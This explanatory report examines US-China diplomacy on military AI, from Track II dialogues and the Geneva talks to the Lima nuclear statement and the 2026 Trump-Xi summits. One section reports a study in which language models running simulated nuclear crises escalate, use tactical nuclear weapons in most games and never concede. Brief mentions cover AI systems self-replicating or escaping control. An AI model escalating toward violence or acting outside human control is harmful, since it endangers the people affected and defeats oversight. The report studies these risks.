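# Should the US and China negotiate bilateral limits on military AI?

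## What did unofficial talks and the Biden-era dialogue produce?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort drone footage and satellite images, pick out targets, and advise commanders on what to do next. It can also steer a weapon through the last stretch of its flight. The United States and China lead the world in AI, and both are building it into their forces. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) gives an estimate of $9.2 billion for global military spending on AI in 2023, double the figure for 2022. That is a small fraction of either country's defence budget.

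An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without a further human decision. Human control means that a person, not a machine, makes a given military decision. Almost everyone endorses human control, but nobody has settled how much the person has to know and do. An officer who spends a few seconds approving each target a machine picks has, in some sense, made a decision. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), American experts define "meaningful human control" more strictly. Operators must decide consciously and know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to be sure that the attack is lawful. They must also be properly trained, and the weapon's makers must have designed and tested it for effective control. The Pentagon's directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation.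 The stricter standard is hard to meet when targeting is fast. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this concern about authenticating targets at a Washington hearing in September 2026.

Rival governments can respond to such dangers with confidence-building measures or binding limits. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without changing either side's forces. The classic example is the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963, which gave the two leaders a way to communicate in a crisis. A binding limit is a formal commitment not to build, deploy or use something, and the other side can hold a state to it. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, Washington and Moscow agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges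 between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to let each other's inspectors check.

The United States and China have no binding limit on military AI. By the time President Joe Biden left office in January 2025, the two governments had held one official meeting on AI and agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. Unofficial talks had taken place over five years.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Diplomats call unofficial talks between scholars, scientists and former officials "Track II". The best documented Track II channel on military AI is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In Brookings' public webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, traced the channel to a conference session on AI at Tsinghua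 in July 2019, after which Brookings proposed a dialogue. The teams met in Beijing that October. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American team, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led the Chinese team.

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said people were talking about an AI arms race at the time, while trust was low and the two sides barely communicated on the subject. He saw a risk that each would build up simply because the other did, and that they would slide into a conflict neither wanted. Meserole also thought that constructive nuclear norms had begun between the two Cold War superpowers and then spread to other countries, so it made sense to start with bilateral talks.

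After three rounds, the leaders published what the teams had until then kept confidential. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, listed four subjects:

- targets that AI weapons should never attack
- proportionality and human oversight
- limits on the data that militaries use to train AI weapons, and on attacks that corrupt it
- the part the two countries should play in writing international norms

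The teams agreed that AI weapons must comply with the law of war, that they should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", and that the talks should continue. Fu thought a worldwide ban on AI weapons was unachievable and militarisation "all but inevitable". The Chinese team instead proposed a five-grade scale of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that negotiators could specify where human involvement is required.

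These agreements are thin. Both governments already said they accept the law of war, and "appropriate" is too vague to settle anything. The working methods are more interesting. Early on, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole considered these among the most useful parts of the dialogue because they removed one argument for haste, that there is no reason to hold back if the other side doesn't understand the dangers and will field unsafe systems anyway. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed war games about accidents in which the players could not tell whose weapon had gone wrong. At the in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team.

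The two teams also compiled separate glossaries and compared them, without trying to agree on shared definitions. They discussed the first six terms in Munich in February 2024, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The American team published its list that August and added to it in March 2025 and January 2026; the Chinese team published its own in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The American definition of an autonomous weapon comes straight from a Pentagon directive. Later entries focus more on dangers than on hardware. One defines an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which includes the case where a government no longer knows which of its own actions will escalate the conflict.

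Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the working group, defended the dictionary, which may seem a modest result for five years of work. Dong said the arguments over words had shown where the two sides saw different risks, at a time when more substantive talks had become difficult. Xiao acknowledged that the experts had built understanding among themselves, but that tension between the governments had limited what they could achieve. The teams have continued to meet and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

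### Other unofficial channels

Another group met in Thailand in May 2024, the same week as the first official talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) names one American participant, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. Shanahan recalled that the two sides talked past each other on autonomous weapons for a long time and did not realise why until both wrote down their definitions.

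In one of this group's exercises, a weapon from "Green-Land" killed a pilot from "Blue-Land" because of a faulty algorithm, and the players soon realized that nobody would believe the apology. The group then began drafting standards for who should investigate such an accident and how the other country can trust that the weapon stays out of service until its owner has fixed it. That would be a confidence-building measure in the strict sense, and a more practical one than most. The discussions were not always friendly. An American participant remembered a Chinese official proposing a 75 per cent safety level and asking, possibly as a joke, whether the other 25 per cent would mean "one dead American".

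Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in July 2023. That October, Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published "The Path to AI Arms Control" in *Foreign Affairs*. The article urged Biden and Xi to discuss the dangers of AI privately at their coming summit and to appoint a joint advisory group of scientists and other experts.

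Scientists also have their own channel, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers proposed red lines for AI development, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. The dialogues mostly concern advanced civilian AI, so they only partly overlap with military AI.

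In all these talks, participants risk giving away what their country's AI can do. *Topics for Track IIs*, a guide from the Washington think tank IAPS, lists this danger, but supporters of the talks tend to overlook it. The American in Thailand assumed that someone in every meeting was there to collect information, and did not mind because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing anyway.

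### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco. Their three main agreements were to hold government talks on AI, renew military contacts and act against the ingredients of fentanyl, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024).

A participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that Track II probably put AI on that list, because the subject is complicated and somebody had to make officials comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their leaders. This is plausible, since members of the group met Pentagon officials before the Thailand round and planned to do so again afterwards. But the participant is anonymous and was praising work they took part in. The two governments also had plenty of other reasons to discuss AI by then. ChatGPT was nearly a year old, and both governments had signed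 the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in Britain two weeks earlier. Unofficial talks may well have helped, but no public evidence shows that they were necessary.

The official meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led an American team from the White House, State and Commerce, according to *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024). Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, according to the ministry's readout, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs. His team included officials from the science, industry and planning ministries, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed its defence ministry as taking part. *How the US and China can cooperate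 to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the meeting as focused on military AI, but neither government's readout mentions military AI.

The two readouts are similar in tone but have little else in common. Watson called the talks "candid and constructive", stressed that AI should be safe and trustworthy, and said that the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese ministry wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and said that China had sternly protested against American "restrictions and pressure".

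The two governments issued no joint statement because neither had set out to write one. Both had low expectations for the talks, according to RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024). It is also hard to see what a statement could have contained. The Chinese delegates sought relief from US export controls on sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and proposed joint research, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). US officials had ruled out technical collaboration.

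The usual explanation for the failure is that the two sides sent mismatched delegations. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, but they met foreign-policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander give the same account. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says instead that generalists ran the meeting on both sides and that technical expertise was "sorely lacking". The lists of delegates don't show which account is right, but Singer's contrast seems too simple, because the American leaders came from the White House and the State Department, and China did bring its science and industry ministries. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a Brookings scholar and former White House official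 who takes part in the Tsinghua dialogue, blamed poor preparation, calling the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides had not agreed on an agenda beforehand.

Some observers expected a second round after Geneva, but none followed. The more likely explanation, visible in the readouts, is that China wanted to talk about chips, the United States refused to, and neither had much to gain from another meeting. The Asia Society account instead attributes the lapse to the change of administration, because the channel depended on a few diplomats and White House staff and ended when they left. That explains 2025 better than 2024, since the Biden team had eight more months in office after Geneva and held no second meeting.

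### Competition alongside the talks

The Biden administration refused, as a matter of policy, to trade access to chips for promises about safety. It began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Its officials saw no contradiction between these restrictions and dialogue. They wanted to stay ahead of China in AI while continuing to talk, so that the rivalry would not lead to an accidental war.

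The Biden administration also tried to write rules without Beijing. In February 2023 the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it say they will review military AI for legality, have senior officials oversee its riskiest uses, test it properly, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These commitments are not binding. More than 50 governments support the declaration, and Perry World House (2026) counts Britain, Japan, South Korea and every EU member among them. China, the country that most worries the Pentagon, declined to sign, so the declaration shows only how America's friends intend to behave.

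In an October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, Biden directed the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and protect the American lead. He also called for international rules. A companion framework prohibited US agencies from certain uses of AI, including removing the human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

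RSIS doubted that anyone can fully separate one issue from the rest of the US-China relationship, and the Geneva talks showed that Washington could not keep dialogue fully separate from pressure. Xiao said in the Brookings webinar that each new batch of sanctions made the unofficial meetings harder to hold, too.

### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also spoke of the need to weigh the risks carefully and "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that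 the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before. This time the official Chinese summary echoed the nuclear statement, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them, not the steps leading up to it. AI could help run the system that warns a president of incoming missiles, or rank the options that advisers present. If the warning were false or the ranking bad, a person would still give the order, and both governments would have kept their word. The United States had already made a broader commitment in its own policy. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for actions that inform the president's decision as well as those that carry it out.

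On AI in conventional weapons, Biden and Xi agreed only to be "prudent and responsible". Perry World House mistakenly describes them as having agreed to prohibit AI control of autonomous weapons, but the readout contains no such prohibition. The leaders also did not define "human control" of nuclear weapons or provide any way to verify that promise. A year later, Breaking Defense (2025) was still urging the two governments to work out implementation and verification. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. Each had its own reasons to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and the two governments negotiated only when and where to say so. By the definitions above, the Lima statement is much closer to a confidence-building measure than to a binding limit.

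Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue take some credit for the presidents' agreement. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who then led the American team, said only, in the Brookings webinar, that the experts had agreed on the principle and that the presidents later endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining magnate whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further, saying that the breakthrough "came from the publication of a common glossary".

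The teams' shared view that humans must make the final nuclear decision was published in April 2024, seven months before Lima, which gives Kahl some support. But the idea was US policy by 2022, and in early May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China to match it, as RSIS records, so the wording has an obvious official source. Forrest's version is weaker still, because the glossary appeared only in August 2024, was never common to the two sides, and has no entry on nuclear decisions. The experts had also agreed in 2020 that AI weapons in general need human oversight, but the Lima text did not include that. Governments do not reliably adopt Track II ideas either. Jiang (2026) cites an earlier dialogue that warned about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, with no visible effect on policy in either capital. Track II may still have mattered by making the principle familiar in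 Beijing before Washington asked for it. R. David Edelman, an American member of the dialogue, counts the governments' "total deniability" as one of its attractions, but that deniability also makes its influence almost impossible to trace.

The dialogue's members now want to build on the sentence. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026) pairs an American and a Chinese author to discuss what the two countries could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security. Other members had made similar attempts. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the American Sisson set out to rank the events that could start an AI-driven military crisis, and the possible responses, so that the two governments would know which to address first. Sisson conceded that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely any such crisis is. In a companion piece, Xiao (2025)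 welcomed the ranking as a starting point but put repairing basic trust first. Xiao wanted each side to identify the areas too sensitive for cooperation, stop expanding them, and keep official channels open in a crisis.

Sun Chenghao, another CISS fellow, makes more specific proposals in the collection by Xiao and colleagues. Sun wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle, which would then be extended to other strategic weapons. Sun also proposes that the US and China review nuclear operations step by step to find where AI adds risk. Sun rejects a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications as unrealistic, and advises against rushing into substantive military talks.

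## What do Beijing and the Trump administration want from talks now?

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration did not use the AI dialogue that Biden's officials had opened in Geneva. When Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, Xi named AI as a promising field for cooperation, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease, according to the Chinese readout. Neither government followed up. The Americans had come for a trade deal, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) leads with fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and Chinese retaliation against US chipmakers.

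By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a formal dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions, but the evidence for that agreement is weaker than the headlines suggested.

### From Mythos to the Washington summit

American interest in talks rose in spring 2026, after the AI company Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. Such a model gives both governments reason to worry about each other's laboratories and about criminals. But there was little sense of shared concern before the first summit. In a White House memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged "industrial-scale" Chinese theft of the most advanced American models, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing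 friendship summit* (2026).

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The summits in May and September produced agreements to improve communication on AI risks, among other things (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A Fudan University commentary (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, presents US-China technology ties as shakier, and its editors wrote of the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

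News of a planned AI dialogue, the first official one under Trump, came out on 21 July. Three days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was willing to carry out the leaders' consensus on AI, according to The Beijing News' *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026). Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to Washington's fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai that month, Asia Times reported.

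Xi met Trump in Washington on 24 September. Early that day, Trump said that "Super Intelligence", his new name for AI, would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China held the same position and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). But China's position was different, and at the White House that day Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported.

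The summit produced modest, practical results. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue, which the Americans call the SI Dialogue, in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but it may matter more for military AI than the other two agreements. If an autonomous weapon killed someone by mistake, the two militaries would need to reach each other quickly, and a channel that civilian officials run for faulty AI models might help little.

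The governments also differed in public over a term they had supposedly agreed on. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had accepted "super intelligence" as the name for the technology. *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (Zhao, 2026) records that when a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about this, a spokesperson answered only that China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording. The reply did not confirm that Xi had accepted the term. The disagreement is minor, but it is a reason for caution when an American official describes what Xi accepted in private.

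On 29 September, five days after the summit, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. This is less of a reversal than it sounds if Trump separates communication from regulation, since a joint rule might restrict American companies and a warning channel does not.

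Defence officials from the two countries met on 2 and 3 November. A week later, in a speech in New York, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the SI Dialogue's purpose. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These are all confidence-building measures that would not limit any weapon.

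### What the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that their understanding on military AI was among the trip's major achievements. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first version could cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second probably would not.

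The Chinese readout does not confirm either version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Military AI is not mentioned there or in the longer Chinese-language text, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), although in the longer text Trump proposes more cooperation in farm goods, energy and "super intelligence".

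The White House does not appear to have published a readout of the meeting. Its *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026) promotes a Fox News interview from Shenzhen, but Trump gave that interview before the meeting, on the evening of 18 November in American time. Afterwards, he told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence, but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Those remarks do not mention armed forces.

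So the claim rests on Bessent. He is probably right that something like it came up, since China gives up little by accepting the principle and Chinese diplomats have endorsed similar language for years. But he may well have put it more firmly than Xi did. Both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons after Lima, though they have no shared sentence from Shenzhen. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

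On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration was an obvious place for a sentence on human control, which would have brought Russia into the Lima principle, as Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants. Reuters' summary does not mention such a sentence. Neither does *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026), a scornful account of the contents that covers United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war.

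There is also no public sign that the SI Dialogue met in November. On 17 November it was still due, and public statements did not identify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officials may have counted the Shenzhen summit as the start, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue, but they have not announced this. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

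### China's official position

Xi's remark about human control matches what Chinese diplomats have been writing for some time. The main document is China's *Position Paper on Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, which it submitted in December 2021 to a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In it, China asks states, especially major powers, to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner" and not to seek "absolute military advantage". China also says that weapons should remain under human control and that people should be able to stop them at any time.

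The phrase "prudent and responsible" from China's 2021 paper appeared in the Lima readout three years later, which suggests that the Chinese side supplied that half of the text. The paper is vague as policy. It sets out principles for states to follow but proposes neither a ban nor a way to check compliance.

China has gone further on autonomous weapons, at least on paper. In April 2018 its delegation in Geneva said that it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and made clear that this did not extend to developing them. China's definition is very narrow. It lists five features:

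- the weapon is lethal
- no human intervenes at any point while it carries out its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills indiscriminately
- it learns and changes in ways that go beyond what its makers expected

In 2022 China used the same features to separate "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones. If a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, the ban would cover only weapons that hardly any army would want. A drone that finds and attacks targets by itself would stay legal if its operator could recall it. On a more generous reading, China at least proposed a legal prohibition while the United States resisted any new treaty. But the United States voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, and China abstained.

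China has followed a similar line at the REAIM summits, a series of international conferences on responsible military AI. In The Hague in February 2023, it joined the United States and others in a short call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, it declined to endorse a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which about 60 countries supported. The blueprint included human control over nuclear weapons, a principle Xi accepted in Lima two months later, so China presumably objected to something else in the text or to the forum. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries signed the final declaration, but China and the United States did not.

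Beijing evidently prefers broad principles to detailed commitments, and the UN to forums that American allies run. The phrase "human control" suits the preference for broad principles because Xi applies it to all AI. It can refer to weapons, to civilian systems that escape their makers, or to the Communist Party's hold over the technology. An American negotiator who wants it to mean something specific about weapons will have to ask for specific wording.

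### Where Chinese scholars and officers differ

The scholars who have spent years in dialogue with Americans, such as Fu Ying, Xiao Qian and Sun, mostly favour gradual restraint. Their moderation is weak evidence of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) thinks.

Some Chinese officers have written about AI in a different tone. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania's study of PLA thinking, collects many of their statements. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who then ran the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, saw AI as a chance for China to overtake its rivals and warned that those who do not disrupt will be disrupted. Chen Hanghui of the Army Command College expected combat to become so fast that commanders would have to hand most decisions to machines. Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) reports that Zeng Yi, an executive at the state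 arms maker Norinco, predicted in 2018 that autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025.

These statements are at least eight years old, and other Chinese defence experts are less confident. Sam Bresnick read dozens of their journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found many complaints, including poor data and the difficulty of testing AI systems properly. Officers who doubt that these systems work have some reason to want humans in charge of them, with or without a diplomatic agreement.

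The disagreement matters because any Chinese negotiator would have to consider whether limits would freeze an American lead. Liu was not discussing treaties, but a general who hopes to overtake the United States has little reason to accept limits while China is behind. Beijing already reasons this way about nuclear weapons. In August 2025 its foreign ministry said it was neither reasonable nor realistic to expect China to join disarmament talks with the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are far larger.

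The fear is stronger for some limits than for others. A cap on computing power or on the capability of military models would keep the weaker side behind, but each side could keep improving its systems under a rule that a person must approve a major attack. Sun's proposal to extend the Lima principle to other strategic weapons and the understanding that Bessent described wouldn't keep the weaker side behind either. It also isn't obvious who would benefit from a freeze, since the two sides disagree about who is ahead. The commentators in Asia Times thought China was gaining, while Bessent called Chinese chipmakers "probably many years behind".

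### Chips

Chips were the main obstacle in Geneva. An obvious solution would be for the United States to loosen its export controls in exchange for Chinese commitments on AI safety or military use. The best argument for this "chips for safety" bargain is that Beijing wants the controls changed more than anything else, and Washington has little else of comparable value to offer.

American analysts mostly reject the trade because the two halves are so unequal. The United States can't take back a chip once it ships, and the buyer can use it to train military models as easily as civilian ones. A promise about how an army uses software is easy to break secretly. It is also unclear what the United States would gain. If Chinese leaders want humans in charge of weapons for their own safety, they will keep them there without a deal, and if they don't, the promise isn't worth much. Bessent has a further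 objection, that the American lead is itself a safety measure and the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using.

Supporters of a bargain can partly answer this objection by pointing out that Washington could release chips in small batches and stop if China violated the deal, and that chips lose much of their value within a few years. But releasing chips in batches helps only if American officials can detect violations, which is the hardest part of limiting military software.

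The Trump administration has also weakened its bargaining position by allowing chip sales in return for money. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. The H200 remains the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, but Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" because China was building its own supply. Asia Times describes a consensus in China that more American curbs only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, and the low orders fit that view. If it is right, offering to relax the curbs will become less useful in negotiations. But low orders for a second-tier chip don't prove that China has lost interest in the best ones.

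On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new restrictions cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Xi criticised protectionism in a speech two days later but still met Trump and called for coordination on AI.

That is better than Geneva, and it suggests that export controls do not have to stop talks. But the Shenzhen talks required almost nothing of either side. The controls would become an obstacle if negotiations covered the computing power behind military AI, because Chinese officials would be discussing limits on hardware that Washington was already denying them.

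### How durable the talks are

The main thing in favour of further talks is that Trump and Xi keep meeting. Bessent said the two countries' leaders had never met so often in a single year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September agreements as an effort to make stability less dependent on the two men, through working-level contacts and military dialogue. Both governments can also use the new channels without giving up any weapons or chips, which makes the channels easy to keep.

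The relationship is still very personal, though. According to Ng, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. That offers little assurance about their successors, and Trump's own views on AI talks are unclear. On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, he also said that he opposed strong regulation of SI and "won't allow that".

Trade could disrupt the talks sooner. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the leaders left decisions on its future and on a set of planned tariff cuts to their meeting in Miami. Rare earths are also unresolved. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that it is easier to show results and build trust in farm trade than in AI and chips. The Treasury secretary speaks for the American side of the AI dialogue and is also responsible for much of the trade agenda. If the truce collapses,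 the same people will have to handle the tariff dispute and keep a new AI channel going, and neither government has publicly said who else would run that channel.

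## Why do American analysts disagree about negotiating?

The American argument over these talks is mainly between arms controllers and China hawks. Arms controllers are analysts and former officials who favour negotiated restraint between rivals. China hawks favour pressure on Beijing and doubt that it keeps agreements. Singer complains in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (2026) that the debate is stuck between people who want full treaties and people who expect progress only if China is desperate.

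Supporters and opponents of negotiating often have different limits in mind. A rule requiring a person to approve a major attack would limit how armed forces use AI. A cap on training advanced models would limit the technology itself, along with the civilian businesses that depend on it. Many of the fiercest objections are to the cap and are much weaker when applied to the rule.

### The case for talking

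In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler urged Trump to raise the subject at the Beijing summit. CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank. The case that they and other arms controllers make has four premises:

- AI speeds up military decisions and can misread what the other side is doing.
- Both countries would lose from a war that began by accident.
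- Governments that have talked beforehand can more easily tell an accident from an attack.
- Talks of this kind need not slow American weapons programmes.

Stokes and Remler ask what would happen if an AI system attacked the wrong computer network, or if one country's drone ship collided with the other's. They want military experts to work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, and then discuss conventional weapons.

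Hardly anyone disputes that both sides would lose from an accidental war. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) points out that China's own 2021 position paper warned of "strategic miscalculation" and escalating conflict. *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar point from James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, who said that Beijing does not want AI agents that escape control hacking its water utilities either.

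Lonergan also defends the claim about American programmes. The SI Dialogue and its incident channel are confidence-building measures, so they would not restrain either country's innovation or change the balance between the two, and they have no means of enforcement.

The premise about telling accidents from attacks has the least evidence. In the Track II exercise about a faulty weapon, the players soon saw that nobody would believe an apology. The exercise shows why governments need a way to explain an accident, but it doesn't show that a dialogue would make the explanation believable. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials give a more practical reason to talk, which is that Washington would learn about Beijing's advances and weaknesses. Beijing would presumably learn something as well.

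### Do AI models escalate?

Researchers have tested the claim about misreading a crisis by putting language models in charge of simulated wars. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

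On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The models picked from a list that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne, who works at King's College London, also built in accidents, in which the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one. Only the side that had made the move was told it was unintended.

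Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76 per cent. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, however badly it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. The accident rule caused two of those cases, but the model had already chosen an expanded nuclear campaign in one and a final nuclear warning in the other.

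GPT-5.2 was so passive in games without a deadline that it lost every one. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won three quarters.

The game's rules explain some of these alarming numbers. The side that took the more violent action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves. Enough territory won the game, so a model that escalated may simply have been playing well. No humans played for comparison, although Payne cites an earlier experiment in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis. Payne concedes that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. All three companies have since released newer models.

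The result about deadlines is the most useful for the debate over talks. An army could test an AI adviser in calm scenarios, find it restrained, and then get very different advice under a deadline in a real crisis. A hawk could correctly reply that the Pentagon can learn this about its own systems without Beijing's help. But an American president also has an interest in how any AI advising Xi would behave, and the US can't test that alone. The game included no hotline or prior agreement, so it cannot show whether talks would have helped.

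### Would China keep its word?

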